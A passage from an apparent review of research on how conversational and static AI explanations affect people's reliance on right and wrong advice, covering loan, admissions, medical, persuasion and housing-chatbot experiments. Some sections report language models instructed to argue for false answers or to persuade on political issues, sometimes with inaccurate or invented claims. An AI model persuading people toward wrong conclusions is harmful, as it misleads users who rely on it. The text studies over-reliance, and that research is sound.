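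### Tutoring compared with reading the same lesson

Education researchers encountered the problem of unequal content much earlier. *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven experiments on teaching physics. When the researchers began the work in 1999, they expected human tutors to be most effective, followed by computer tutors and then reading.

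One of their questions was about a head-on collision between a light car and a heavy truck. Students had to explain which vehicle experiences the greater force and which has the greater change in motion. (The forces are equal, but the car's motion changes more because it has less mass.) After typing an answer, some students discussed it with a human tutor or with one of two computer programs, Why2-Atlas and Why2-AutoTutor. Others read short lessons and then revised their answers. Everyone saw an ideal answer at the end.

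To match the content, the team rewrote the Why2-Atlas dialogues as plain text. Where the program asked for the direction of the gravitational force on a pumpkin, the text stated that the force acts downwards. Readers got a lesson on every likely mistake, whether or not they had made it.

The human tutors did not follow a script, so in the first experiment the researchers compared the tutors' messages with the other versions using latent semantic analysis, a statistical measure of how similar texts are in content. The average similarity was 0.68, where 1 means identical. The two computer tutors had a similarity of 0.69 to each other.

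The table shows average scores on a multiple-choice test after the lessons, adjusted for what students knew beforehand. The tests changed between experiments, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Experiment | Taken college physics? | Reading material | Tutored students | Readers | Significant overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Matched lessons | 76% to 78% | 79% | No |
| 2 | Yes | Textbook passages | 73% | 61% | Yes |
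| 3 | Yes | Matched lessons, fewer problems | 72% | 66% | No |
| 4 | No | Matched lessons, written for physics students | 74% spoken, 66% typed | 57% | Yes |
| 5 | No | Similar lessons, fewer problems | 63% to 67% | 60% | No |
| 6 and 7 | No | Matched lessons, rewritten for beginners | 47% to 50% | 49% | No |

In the first experiment, readers learnt as much in about an hour as tutored students did in two to three hours, not counting the time the tutored students spent waiting for human tutors to type.

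The second experiment shows that the tutor's measured advantage depends heavily on the static material it is compared with. Why2-AutoTutor had done no better than the matched lessons, but it did much better than textbook passages, whose readers scored no higher than students who had received no teaching. The textbook mainly introduced principles, while the tutor and the test concentrated on applying them. Textbook readers also wrote no answers during the lesson. If the textbook had been the only comparison, an experimenter could easily have credited the whole gain to dialogue.

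Dialogue may still have a small benefit even when the lessons are matched. In the third experiment, which included tests a week later, tutored students did better on 14 of 17 measures, although no single difference was significant. VanLehn and colleagues found that this pattern was unlikely to be due to chance. However, the measures came from the same students and often from the same essays, so they are not independent.

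Dialogue helped in the fourth experiment, where students who had never taken college physics studied material written for students who had. Their scores were 0.80 standard deviations higher with typed tutoring than with reading, and 1.64 higher with spoken tutoring. Eight of the 42 students who started tutoring dropped out, while all 20 readers finished, so the tutored groups may have ended up with more motivated students. The dropouts had scored the same as the others on the first test, which makes this less of a concern. In the fifth experiment, only students who started with low scores did better with a human tutor than with the text, and that comparison included only 20 people. When the researchers rewrote the lessons for beginners, the advantage of tutoring largely disappeared.

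VanLehn and colleagues conclude that dialogue helps when material is too hard for students to follow alone but manageable with help. One possible reason is that tutors fill gaps in what students know. For example, the physics lessons were written for readers who already knew how to analyse horizontal and vertical motion separately, and a tutor could explain this to a beginner who was lost. If tutors did this, the groups did not get the same information in the experiment where dialogue helped most, and a fuller text might have worked as well as dialogue.

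This account fits some of the experiments on AI explanations. In Singapore, talking to an expert helped people who could not make sense of a heatmap alone. In Karlsruhe, students managed well with fixed weights, and sliders added nothing. The bicycle experiment fits less well, because people with written answers still had plenty to learn, getting about half of the questions about the model wrong. The comparison with tutoring is also imperfect, because a physics tutor keeps asking questions that the student has to answer, whereas in most explanation chats the user asks the questions.

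*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports gains from tutoring with a language model, but the groups it compared did not get the same content. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Pupils who got a maths question wrong received either a hint written in advance for that mistake or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

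| | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a second attempt at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Tutoring had a large advantage over hints when pupils repeated the question they had just discussed, and a much smaller one when they moved on to a new topic. Even the smaller gain may come from extra content, because a chat can contain far more explanation than a hint. LearnLM led the other kind of tutoring by 5.5 percentage points on the next topic, but this difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. Both kinds of tutoring took place by chat, so any real difference between them would have to come from how the tutors used it.

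## Language-model explainers and reliance on wrong advice

People who take advice from an AI system have to notice when it is wrong, and a fluent explanation could make this harder. In their loan experiment, He and colleagues tested this by explaining the same advice through a dashboard and three kinds of chat. Users of a chat run by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, were the least likely to keep a right answer when the AI's advice contradicted it.

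### Five versions of the same loan advice

The analysis covers 306 online participants, who each judged ten loan applications. A conventional classifier gave the advice, and the researchers chose the applications so that it was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot, 20 people without advice were right on about 60%, so following the AI was reasonable on average. Participants judged each application alone, saw the advice, and could then change their answer. Both times, they named the three items that had influenced them most.

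The five groups differed in the explanation that came with the advice:

- No explanation: only the classifier's advice.
- Dashboard: tabs for SHAP scores, a counterfactual, a what-if tool, a curve showing the general effect of one item, and the path through a decision tree.
- Scripted chat: the same five explanations, which users opened by clicking on prepared questions.
- Steered chat: the scripted chat, with extra messages comparing the three items a user had named with the model's explanation.
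- GPT-4 chat: users typed freely or used suggested questions, and GPT-4 chose among the five explanation methods and put the results into words.

The table shows the averages for each group.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steered chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 61 | 61 | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
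| Switching | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RAIR (switched when the AI was right) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR (kept a right answer when the AI was wrong) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Minutes for the whole study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

All four groups with explanations agreed with the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations and had a significantly lower RSR. Only the scripted chat raised RAIR significantly. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059), and no group reached the classifier's accuracy of 70%.

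The GPT-4 group also had a significantly lower RSR than the dashboard group and took almost twice as long. The researchers paid participants for an estimated half hour, plus five pence for each correct decision, so some people may have accepted the advice just to finish.

### How much wrong advice people followed

The GPT-4 group's discrimination score is 0.48 + 0.11 − 1 = −0.41, which is weak evidence that these users switched to wrong advice far more readily than to right advice. The score includes RSR, which is unreliable in this experiment because it depends on at most three decisions per person. The AI was wrong on only three applications, the same three for everyone, and RSR counts only those that the user first judged correctly.

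Some people will have had no such case, and so no RSR. The averages suggest that the analysis may have scored them as zero. When a user and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so each person's accuracy on disagreements lies between their RAIR and their RSR. Yet in the steered-chat group, average accuracy on disagreements was 0.55, higher than both the average RAIR (0.52) and the average RSR (0.26). This can also happen if people differ in how many disagreements of each kind they had, so it is not proof. But if missing scores were counted as zero, the published RSR values are too low.

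Accuracy and agreement give a sturdier estimate, because they cover all ten decisions by every participant. Let r be the number of right recommendations that an average user followed, and w the number of wrong ones. Users decide correctly when they follow right advice or reject wrong advice, so

r + w = 10 × agreement

r + (3 − w) = 10 × accuracy.

For the GPT-4 group, r + w = 8.9 and r − w = 3.3, so the average user followed 6.1 of the seven right recommendations and 2.8 of the three wrong ones. The next table gives the results for all five groups. It also shows the expected accuracy, calculated with the formula from Schoeffer and colleagues, of users who follow the same share of advice but cannot tell right advice from wrong.

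| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steered chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Wrong advice followed | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Actual accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Expected accuracy without discrimination | 60% | 64% | 66% | 64% | 66% |

Rounding could shift the figures for wrong advice by about two percentage points. The figures are high partly because people sometimes made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice.

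Every group's accuracy was within about three points of what users would achieve if they couldn't tell right advice from wrong. Explanations led people to accept more of both, so accuracy hardly changed. The GPT-4 chat looks worse than the dashboard here too, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the RSR values. Chat users accepted an average of 2.8 wrong recommendations, compared with 2.55 for dashboard users, or one more for every four people.

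### What the loan experiment tested

The scripted chat did not differ significantly from the dashboard in understanding, trust or reliance, so the statistical tests don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that conversation can bring better understanding and higher trust than a dashboard. People with a dashboard, scripted chat or steered chat rated the system as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but these three groups did not differ significantly from one another.

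The abstract also says that the language model amplified over-reliance. The GPT-4 group's RSR was significantly lower than the dashboard group's, but not significantly lower than the scripted-chat group's. The evidence that more fluent conversation made a chat more harmful is therefore weaker than the evidence that the GPT-4 chat did worse than the dashboard. The dashboard was itself interactive, so the experiment can't show whether any of these interfaces led to more or less over-reliance than a static explanation would have.

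The preregistered plan did not include the GPT-4 group. Aishwarya's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (2023), reports on 245 people in the other four groups. Its group sizes and all its averages and standard deviations for accuracy and reliance match the paper's, and the paper's other two authors supervised it. The thesis almost certainly describes the same participants, so it is not an independent replication.

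The thesis dates from July 2023 and doesn't mention a GPT-4 group, so He and colleagues probably recruited that group later. If so, they did not randomly assign participants to GPT-4 or the dashboard, and some of the difference could reflect who took part at each time.

Aishwarya also looked at the answers participants gave before seeing the advice on each case. These first answers agreed with the AI more often in the scripted and steered chat groups than in the group without explanations. Chat users had apparently learned from earlier cases to answer somewhat more like the model, and may have picked up its mistakes too. They would then disagree with the AI less often, leaving even fewer cases for calculating RSR.

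The paper defines objective feature understanding as how closely the items participants named matched the model's SHAP ranking. GPT-4 users also scored significantly lower on this measure than the other three groups with explanations. In the thesis, those three groups each averaged 0.88 out of 1, and the group without explanations averaged 0.79.

A low score can reflect disagreement with the model rather than poor understanding, but GPT-4 users agreed with 89% of the advice, so they may have accepted the AI's conclusions without adopting its reasons. Across participants, higher scores correlated with higher accuracy (0.33), but also with more agreement (0.47) and lower RSR (−0.30). People who reasoned more like the model tended to follow its advice, including when it was wrong.

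The GPT-4 chat also differed from the dashboard in content. Its 61 users sent 1,946 messages, about three per application, and only around 40% came from the suggested questions. Some users asked the chat to assess whether the applicant was creditworthy, which a dashboard can't do, so chat users may have received a second endorsement of the classifier's advice.

### Matching figures in a study of drone security

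The preprint *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 57 people with some knowledge of AI checked 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system was right on 14 of the alerts. One group had no explanations, another got them from a dashboard, and the third got them from a chat that used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

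The preprint's averages and standard deviations for agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR are the same, to two decimal places, as those for the loan experiment's groups with no explanation, a dashboard and GPT-4. The H statistics, which measure how much groups differ in rank, are also the same in both papers, at 33.66 for agreement, 19.14 for switching, 11.01 for RAIR and 38.26 for RSR. These H values come from 306 people in five groups in the loan experiment, but from 57 people in three groups in the preprint.

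For accuracy, the preprint and the loan experiment report the same test statistic, standard deviations and average without explanations, but the preprint's averages are higher for the dashboard (0.74 compared with 0.65) and the chat (0.71 compared with 0.63). The preprint does not explain the matching figures, so its results should not count as independent evidence that language-model chats increase over-reliance.

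### When discussion reduced over-reliance

An earlier experiment, reported in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), found the opposite effect and did include a static explanation. In it, 153 people predicted whether applicants would get into a US graduate programme. One group of 51 made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction with feature attributions, and could then revise their own. Another 48 discussed the prediction with a language model, and 54 had no AI help.

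The discussion worked as follows:

1. The participant estimated how much each attribute, such as grades or country, raised or lowered the applicant's chances.
2. The screen showed the AI's estimates next to the participant's and highlighted large differences.
3. The participant argued, asked questions or answered the AI's questions in a chat. The language model based its replies on the prediction model and its training data.
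4. The AI could move its own estimate towards the participant's.

The size of this last adjustment depended on how uncertain the AI was (U, from 0 to 1) and how strong the system judged the participant's argument to be (S):

new AI estimate = [(1 − U) × AI estimate + S × participant's estimate] ÷ (1 − U + S).

Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 10 percentage points to the chance of admission, while the participant thinks they subtract 2. If U is 0.2 and S is 0.4, the AI's new estimate is (8 − 0.8) ÷ 1.2, or 6 percentage points.

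| | Static explanation | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement | 68% | 57% |
| Switching | 51% | 23% |
| Wrong advice followed | 65% | 47% |
| Right advice rejected | 29% | 32% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 4.47 |
| Seconds per decision (median) | 33 | 236 |

All of these differences are significant except the one in how often participants rejected right advice. People who took part in the discussion followed wrong advice less often, and they did not clearly reject right advice more often. Fifteen of them noticed that the model favoured American applicants over Asian ones. Participants with the static explanation were more confident than people without AI help, but no more accurate.

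However, the experiment's conditions favoured scepticism. Each person judged only four applicants, and the AI was right on two of them, so someone who ignored it completely lost nothing on average. People rarely switched after a discussion, and their accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people with no AI. The increase in how often people rejected right advice is also uncertain, because with groups of this size the true change could be anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 14.

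A better AI could change which format comes out ahead. For an AI that is right with probability p, the rates in the table give these accuracies:

- Discussion: 0.68p + 0.53(1 − p)
- Static explanation: 0.71p + 0.35(1 − p)

At p = 0.7, as in the loan experiment, discussion would still lead by about three points (63.5% to 60.2%). The two would be equal at about p = 0.86, and the static explanation would lead above that. This assumes people would follow right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, which is doubtful because they might trust a more accurate AI more.

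The advantage of discussion may also come from something other than talking. Both groups made a prediction before they saw the AI's, but only the discussion group had to commit to a view on every attribute. That group also spent seven times as long on each decision. In the loan experiment, the steered chat also drew on people's own reasons, but it did not lead to significantly better reliance than the ordinary scripted chat. However, it asked for only three reasons, and the AI never changed its advice.

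### A language model told to argue for wrong answers

The chats in the loan and admissions experiments explained the output of a separate prediction model. A language model can also give the advice itself and defend it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people resist a model that argues for an assigned answer, whether true or false. Their first experiment used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025.

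The 123 students in this experiment answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with the model. They learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued against the student's first answer.

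| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students it persuaded in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half of the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

Students did learn from experience, but a model that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded most of them. They had noticed its errors, and rated it as wrong far more often than did students whose model was always right. The fifth question was always one they had felt unsure about (average confidence 21%), so they were easier to persuade than they would have been on a question they felt sure about.

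The model always disagreed with students in the fifth conversation, so the results give RAIR and RSR directly. Students whose first answer was wrong switched to the right answer 76% of the time (RAIR 0.76), and students whose first answer was right switched to the wrong answer 82% of the time (RSR 0.18). The two switching rates did not differ significantly, so students showed no sign of being able to tell true arguments from false ones. Their accuracy on these questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. The five conversations averaged little more than a minute each, which left little time to examine an argument.

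Jones and colleagues found that the model's track record no longer helped students when they did not find out the correct answers. Without this feedback, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. Few people who ask an AI for advice at work find out within minutes whether it was correct.

Another of their experiments found conversation substantially more persuasive than a static hint. But the hint stated which answer was correct without giving a reason, so the difference may come from the model's arguments rather than the chance to reply. A static page with the model's best argument would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers also told the model to persuade people and allowed it to give false information, so the results show how far a conversation can mislead people but not how often an ordinary explanation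 does.

Lomo and Singh (2025), in *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, proposed a more direct comparison of static and conversational explanations. Participants would judge whether statements were deceptive, with help from either static graphics or a dialogue. The researchers expected dialogue to help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but the paper gives no results. Kruschel and colleagues compared a language-model chat with written answers in their bicycle experiment, but they measured forecast errors and did not calculate RAIR or RSR.

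### Fixed text can have the same effect

People can also over-rely on a language model's explanations without conversing with it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, just reading the explanations increased participants' reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Participants who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

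The format of a static explanation can greatly affect how often people follow wrong advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology experiment, compared several formats of language-model advice to physicians. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, physicians followed a standard answer 30.6% of the time and a step-by-step explanation 30.4% of the time. When the model instead listed several possible diagnoses, they followed its top suggestion 80.0% of the time. This gap between static formats is far larger than the gap between the dashboard and the GPT-4 chat in the loan experiment, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

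Language-model explanations can also help people find errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used an AI that correctly answered 60% of the study's questions, which came from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

| | AI's answer only | With a language model's explanation | With an expert's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% |
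| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% |

Language-model explanations improved both rates, which together imply an accuracy of about 73%, compared with 49% for the AI's answer alone. Readers can check each step of an explanation against the text of an LSAT question, which contains everything needed to reach the answer. A loan applicant's file doesn't contain the outcome of the loan, so even a careful reader may be unable to tell that the advice is wrong. Even on the LSAT questions, people with the language model's explanation missed the right answer in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

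### Physicians and answers with citations

Citations also let users check an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question with links to its sources. It used Llama 4 Scout, an openly available model newer than the GPT-4 in the loan experiment. The 46 participants were physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, so they knew much more about their task than the people in most of the other experiments.

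Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw the system's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, which gives a discrimination score of 0.29, so the physicians could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, unlike the students who argued with GPT-4.5.

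However, their ability to resist wrong advice depended heavily on the citations.

| | At least one source seemed to support the system's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| RSR | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| Discrimination | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The overall discrimination score is higher than either score in the table because support from a source was a useful clue. The system was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians rating them saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% when they did not. Following this clue helped on average, but when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians whose first answer was right gave it up in 15 of 23 cases.

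Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing and unconvincing sources at random. A physician who already found the system's answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously, in which case the citation did not cause the change of mind. The RSR figures also come from only 48 decisions.

The physicians could not question the system, and no comparison group used a chat or received answers without citations. The experiment therefore can't show whether conversation would have helped. A physician who asked how a source supported the answer might have found that it didn't, or might have received another plausible argument for the same mistake.

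## Why conversation can raise agreement without better judgement

Researchers have proposed several reasons why conversation could worsen over-reliance on a language model's advice. People may overestimate how much an explanation has taught them, find one-sided arguments persuasive, trust a chat because it resembles talking to a person, or decide that checking the advice isn't worth the effort. Conversation can't be the only cause, though, because people sometimes follow wrong advice more often after only reading a model's explanation.

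### What extra agreement does to accuracy

Each of these could make users follow right and wrong advice more often to a similar degree. Suppose that an interface raises the rate at which users switch to the AI's answer by the same amount, d, whether the AI is right or wrong. RAIR then rises by d and RSR falls by d, so discrimination stays the same. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy changes by

d × (the AI's accuracy − the accuracy of users' first answers).

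Cases that both got right add equally to the two accuracies and cancel out, which leaves only the cases where switching matters.

In the loan experiment, explanations raised switching by about 26 percentage points. The AI was right on 70% of the applications, and people in a small pilot were right on about 60%, so the formula predicts a gain in accuracy of 2.6 points, close to the actual average of just under three. If the AI had been right only half of the time, the same increase in switching would have lowered these users' accuracy by 2.6 points.

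### Feeling informed until the test

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether people who explore an AI system's explanations experience the illusion of explanatory depth, in which they feel that they understand the system until they have to explain it or use what they know. Forty people from a university took part under supervision by video call, and 107 others, nearly all graduates, took part online without supervision.

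Participants played private lenders on an imaginary website. They saw a table of sixteen loan requests, each with a risk of default predicted by a random forest. Red cells marked details that raised the risk, blue cells marked details that lowered it, and SHAP scores showed by how much. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's risk by seven percentage points from the average of 32%. The explanation was interactive because participants could also load new requests, or invent one and see its predicted risk.

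Participants rated their understanding several times on a scale of 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they also thought they knew how features might interact.

| Average rating after this stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
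| Describing the model's behaviour in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions about what the model would predict. Supervised participants got 2.85 right on average and online participants got 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. After seeing their results, online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

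Most of these people's overconfidence did not come from the explanations. Online participants had already rated themselves 4.33 after seeing only the predictions, and the explanations added 0.42. The test was also strict. In six of the questions, participants had to choose one of five risk ranges, and a near miss counted as wrong. Some may therefore have lowered their ratings too far.

Six supervised participants thought aloud as they explored, and their comments suggest how the false confidence arose. They often noticed an unusual case and turned it into a rule, for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk. Such a rule could leave out another feature that mattered, such as gender. SHAP makes this mistake easy because it gives each feature a single score, which doesn't show how features combine.

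Describing the model lowered supervised participants' ratings but had no significant effect on those of online participants, who spent less time on the description (6.7 minutes compared with 10.9). Most explanation chats never ask users to describe anything, so a user can finish a long conversation without attempting the kind of task that might expose gaps in their understanding.

Chromik and colleagues did not include a static explanation or a chat for comparison, so their experiment can't show whether conversation strengthens the illusion. Participants also had no advice to accept or reject, so it can't show whether the illusion causes over-reliance. In their loan experiment, He and colleagues attribute over-reliance to the illusion, but they did not measure how people's ratings changed after a test. Their evidence is the correlations between participants' ratings and behaviour.

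| Participants' rating | Correlation with agreement | Correlation with RSR | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanations improved their understanding of the influential features | 0.25 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| The explanations were useful | 0.36 | −0.30 | 0.13 |
| They trusted the AI | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.15 |

People who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding agreed with the AI more often and abandoned more correct answers, but they were hardly more accurate. People whose reasons matched the model's did have higher accuracy.

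A trusting disposition could lie behind both the ratings and the behaviour. He and colleagues measured participants' general tendency to trust automated systems, which correlated 0.34 with felt understanding, 0.22 with agreement and −0.19 with RSR. If x is felt understanding, y is the behaviour and z is this tendency to trust, the correlation that remains after allowing for z is

(r<sub>xy</sub> − r<sub>xz</sub> × r<sub>yz</sub>) ÷ √[(1 − r<sub>xz</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>yz</sub>²)].

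This gives about 0.19 for agreement and −0.25 for RSR, so a trusting disposition accounts for only a small part of the relationship. However, participants gave these ratings after making all their decisions, so those who had followed the advice may have rated the explanations highly to justify following it.

The ratings also don't explain why GPT-4 users did worse than dashboard users, because GPT-4 users reported slightly less trust in the system, though the difference was not significant. The income experiment counts against a simple link between conversation and the illusion, because chat users learnt more about the model without feeling that they understood it better.

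### Persuasion by weight of evidence

People can find a model's arguments convincing without feeling that they understand the model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the persuasive effect of conversation in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Language models tried to persuade participants to agree with a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a percentage scale before and after the conversation. In two of the experiments, some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model.

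Conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved opinions by 2.9 points more than its static message did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. These figures imply that the messages shifted opinions by about seven points and the conversations by about ten. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Hackenburg and colleagues note that smaller recent studies had found a different result about the advantage of conversation.

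The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so they had room for far more claims. Across the researchers' instructions to the models, each extra factual claim went with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, ten to twelve extra claims would account for the whole advantage over the static message. Comparing the conversations with a longer static message that made as many claims would have shown how much the chance to reply added.

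Giving the models personal information about participants added only 0.43 points. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with a basic instruction. But this instruction also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with others.

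When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive, so false claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. The amount of apparent evidence seems to matter more than whether it is true. If so, a chatbot could make a wrong recommendation as convincing as a right one by giving many reasons for it.

The loan experiment offers weak evidence of the same process. GPT-4 users opened more feature attributions, counterfactuals and what-if explanations than users of the other two chats, but far fewer curves showing a feature's general effect (3.6 per person, compared with about 14). They therefore saw more about the recommendation in front of them and less about how the model behaved overall. Menu order may explain part of this difference, because the other two chats always listed their questions in the same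 order.

Results about political opinions don't translate directly into results about decisions. There is no agreed correct opinion about taxation, so researchers can only record whether people moved towards the model's position. When advice can be right or wrong, the same movement can make a decision better or worse. A three-point shift on a percentage scale also might not change a yes-or-no decision. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, whereas a model explaining its advice in a chat is not normally told to.

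The experiments by Jones and colleagues come closer, because their questions had correct answers, but GPT-4.5 was instructed to persuade there too. No experiment has yet compared a neutral explanation chat with a static text containing the same arguments and measured both RAIR and RSR.

### Trust in a chat that is always wrong

Some researchers think people trust conversational systems because these systems resemble a human adviser. Gupta, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *To Trust or Not To Trust*, compared a chatbot and a web form as ways to find student housing in Delft, in the Netherlands. Each participant received a description of a student's needs, such as a monthly budget or a place near a supermarket. Only one house in the database met all the needs described.

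The web form listed the preferences for participants to fill in. The chatbot greeted participants and collected the same information through typed messages or suggested replies. It was scripted and did not use a modern language model. Both interfaces then recommended a house, which participants could accept or reject after looking through the full list. For half the participants, the system recommended the right house if they had entered the preferences correctly. For the others, it always recommended a wrong one.

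Gupta and colleagues recruited 240 people and analysed 456 searches by 228 of them.

| | Form, accurate system | Chat, accurate system | Form, inaccurate system | Chat, inaccurate system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.35 | 3.87 | 2.37 | 3.45 |
| Chose the right house | 63% | 65% | 53% | 42% |
| Opened the full list | 72% | 38% | 86% | 65% |
| Minutes per search | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 3.9 |

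People trusted a chatbot that was always wrong more than an accurate web form. Chat users still trusted the accurate chatbot more than the inaccurate one, while form users rated both versions of the form almost the same. The chat therefore did not stop people from responding to mistakes, but it raised trust far more than the mistakes lowered it.

With the inaccurate system, chat users chose the right house 11 percentage points less often than form users. Given the number of searches, the true difference could be anywhere from about 24 points worse to two points better for chat users, and the range is probably slightly wider because each person made two searches. With the accurate system, both groups chose the right house almost equally often.

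The trust scores are hard to interpret because they came from a general questionnaire about recommendation systems. It included questions about whether the system was easy to use and the interface was adequate, and the researchers used many of the same questions to measure satisfaction. People who simply disliked the form would have given it a low trust score.

Gupta and colleagues had expected a more human-like interface to earn more trust, but they did not measure how human-like participants found either interface. The two also differed in layout and in how people entered information. Researchers could isolate the effect of human-likeness by comparing two chats that have the same content and controls, but giving only one a name and a friendly manner.

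Lomo, Singh and Ray (2026), in *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, propose that an interactive explanation makes the system seem more human, which affects whether users think it is trying to help or to persuade them, and therefore how much they rely on it. They draw on the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a marketing theory about how people respond when they recognise an attempt to persuade them.

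Human-likeness could therefore raise or lower agreement. Users may follow advice more readily if the system seems like a helpful colleague, but resist it if the system seems like a salesperson. Lomo and colleagues describe an experiment in which 100 people judge whether hotel reviews are deceptive, with either static or interactive explanations. Their abstract gives no findings, so we can't tell from it which effect is stronger.

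### The price of checking

The housing experiment provides better evidence about checking than about human-likeness. The inaccurate system never recommended the right house, so participants had to open the full list to find it. They opened it in 86% of searches with the form and 65% with the chat. They ended with the right house in 53% of all searches with the form and 42% with the chat. Among searches where they opened the list, the success rates were therefore similar, at 62% with the form and about 65% with the chat.

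People who looked at the list therefore did about as well with the chat as with the form. The chat's lower overall score came from users who did not look. Gupta and colleagues suggest higher trust made chat users less careful, but the list may also have been less convenient to open and read in the chat. Participants chose whether to look, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways too.

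Checking also took time. Form users opened the list more often and spent over a minute longer on each search. With the accurate system, the extra checking brought no visible benefit, so people who accept advice without checking may be reasonably judging that it isn't worth the effort.

For someone who otherwise plans to accept the advice, the most that a check can be expected to gain is

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check leads to the right answer × reward for a right answer.

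The loan experiment offered a five-pence bonus and gave advice that was wrong 30% of the time, so even a perfect check was worth only 1.5 pence on average. At the basic pay of £4 for an estimated half hour, participants earned that in about seven seconds. They spent much longer on each application, so money was clearly not their only motive, but the bonus gave them little reason to examine advice closely. A bank would lose far more from a bad loan, so its staff might check more, unless they had too many applications to get through.

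Explanations can make checking easier when they point to something users can verify, as the explanations of LSAT answers did. A conversation could also help by answering a specific doubt, but each reply may contain new claims that need checking. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, and few people would look up all 22 after a nine-minute chat.

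### Giving reasons against the advice

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested two ways to reduce over-reliance, using an assistant that changed its behaviour according to how much the user trusted it. The first was to give reasons against the advice, which should help if one-sided arguments cause over-reliance. The second was to add a delay, which should help even without new information if people accept advice too quickly.

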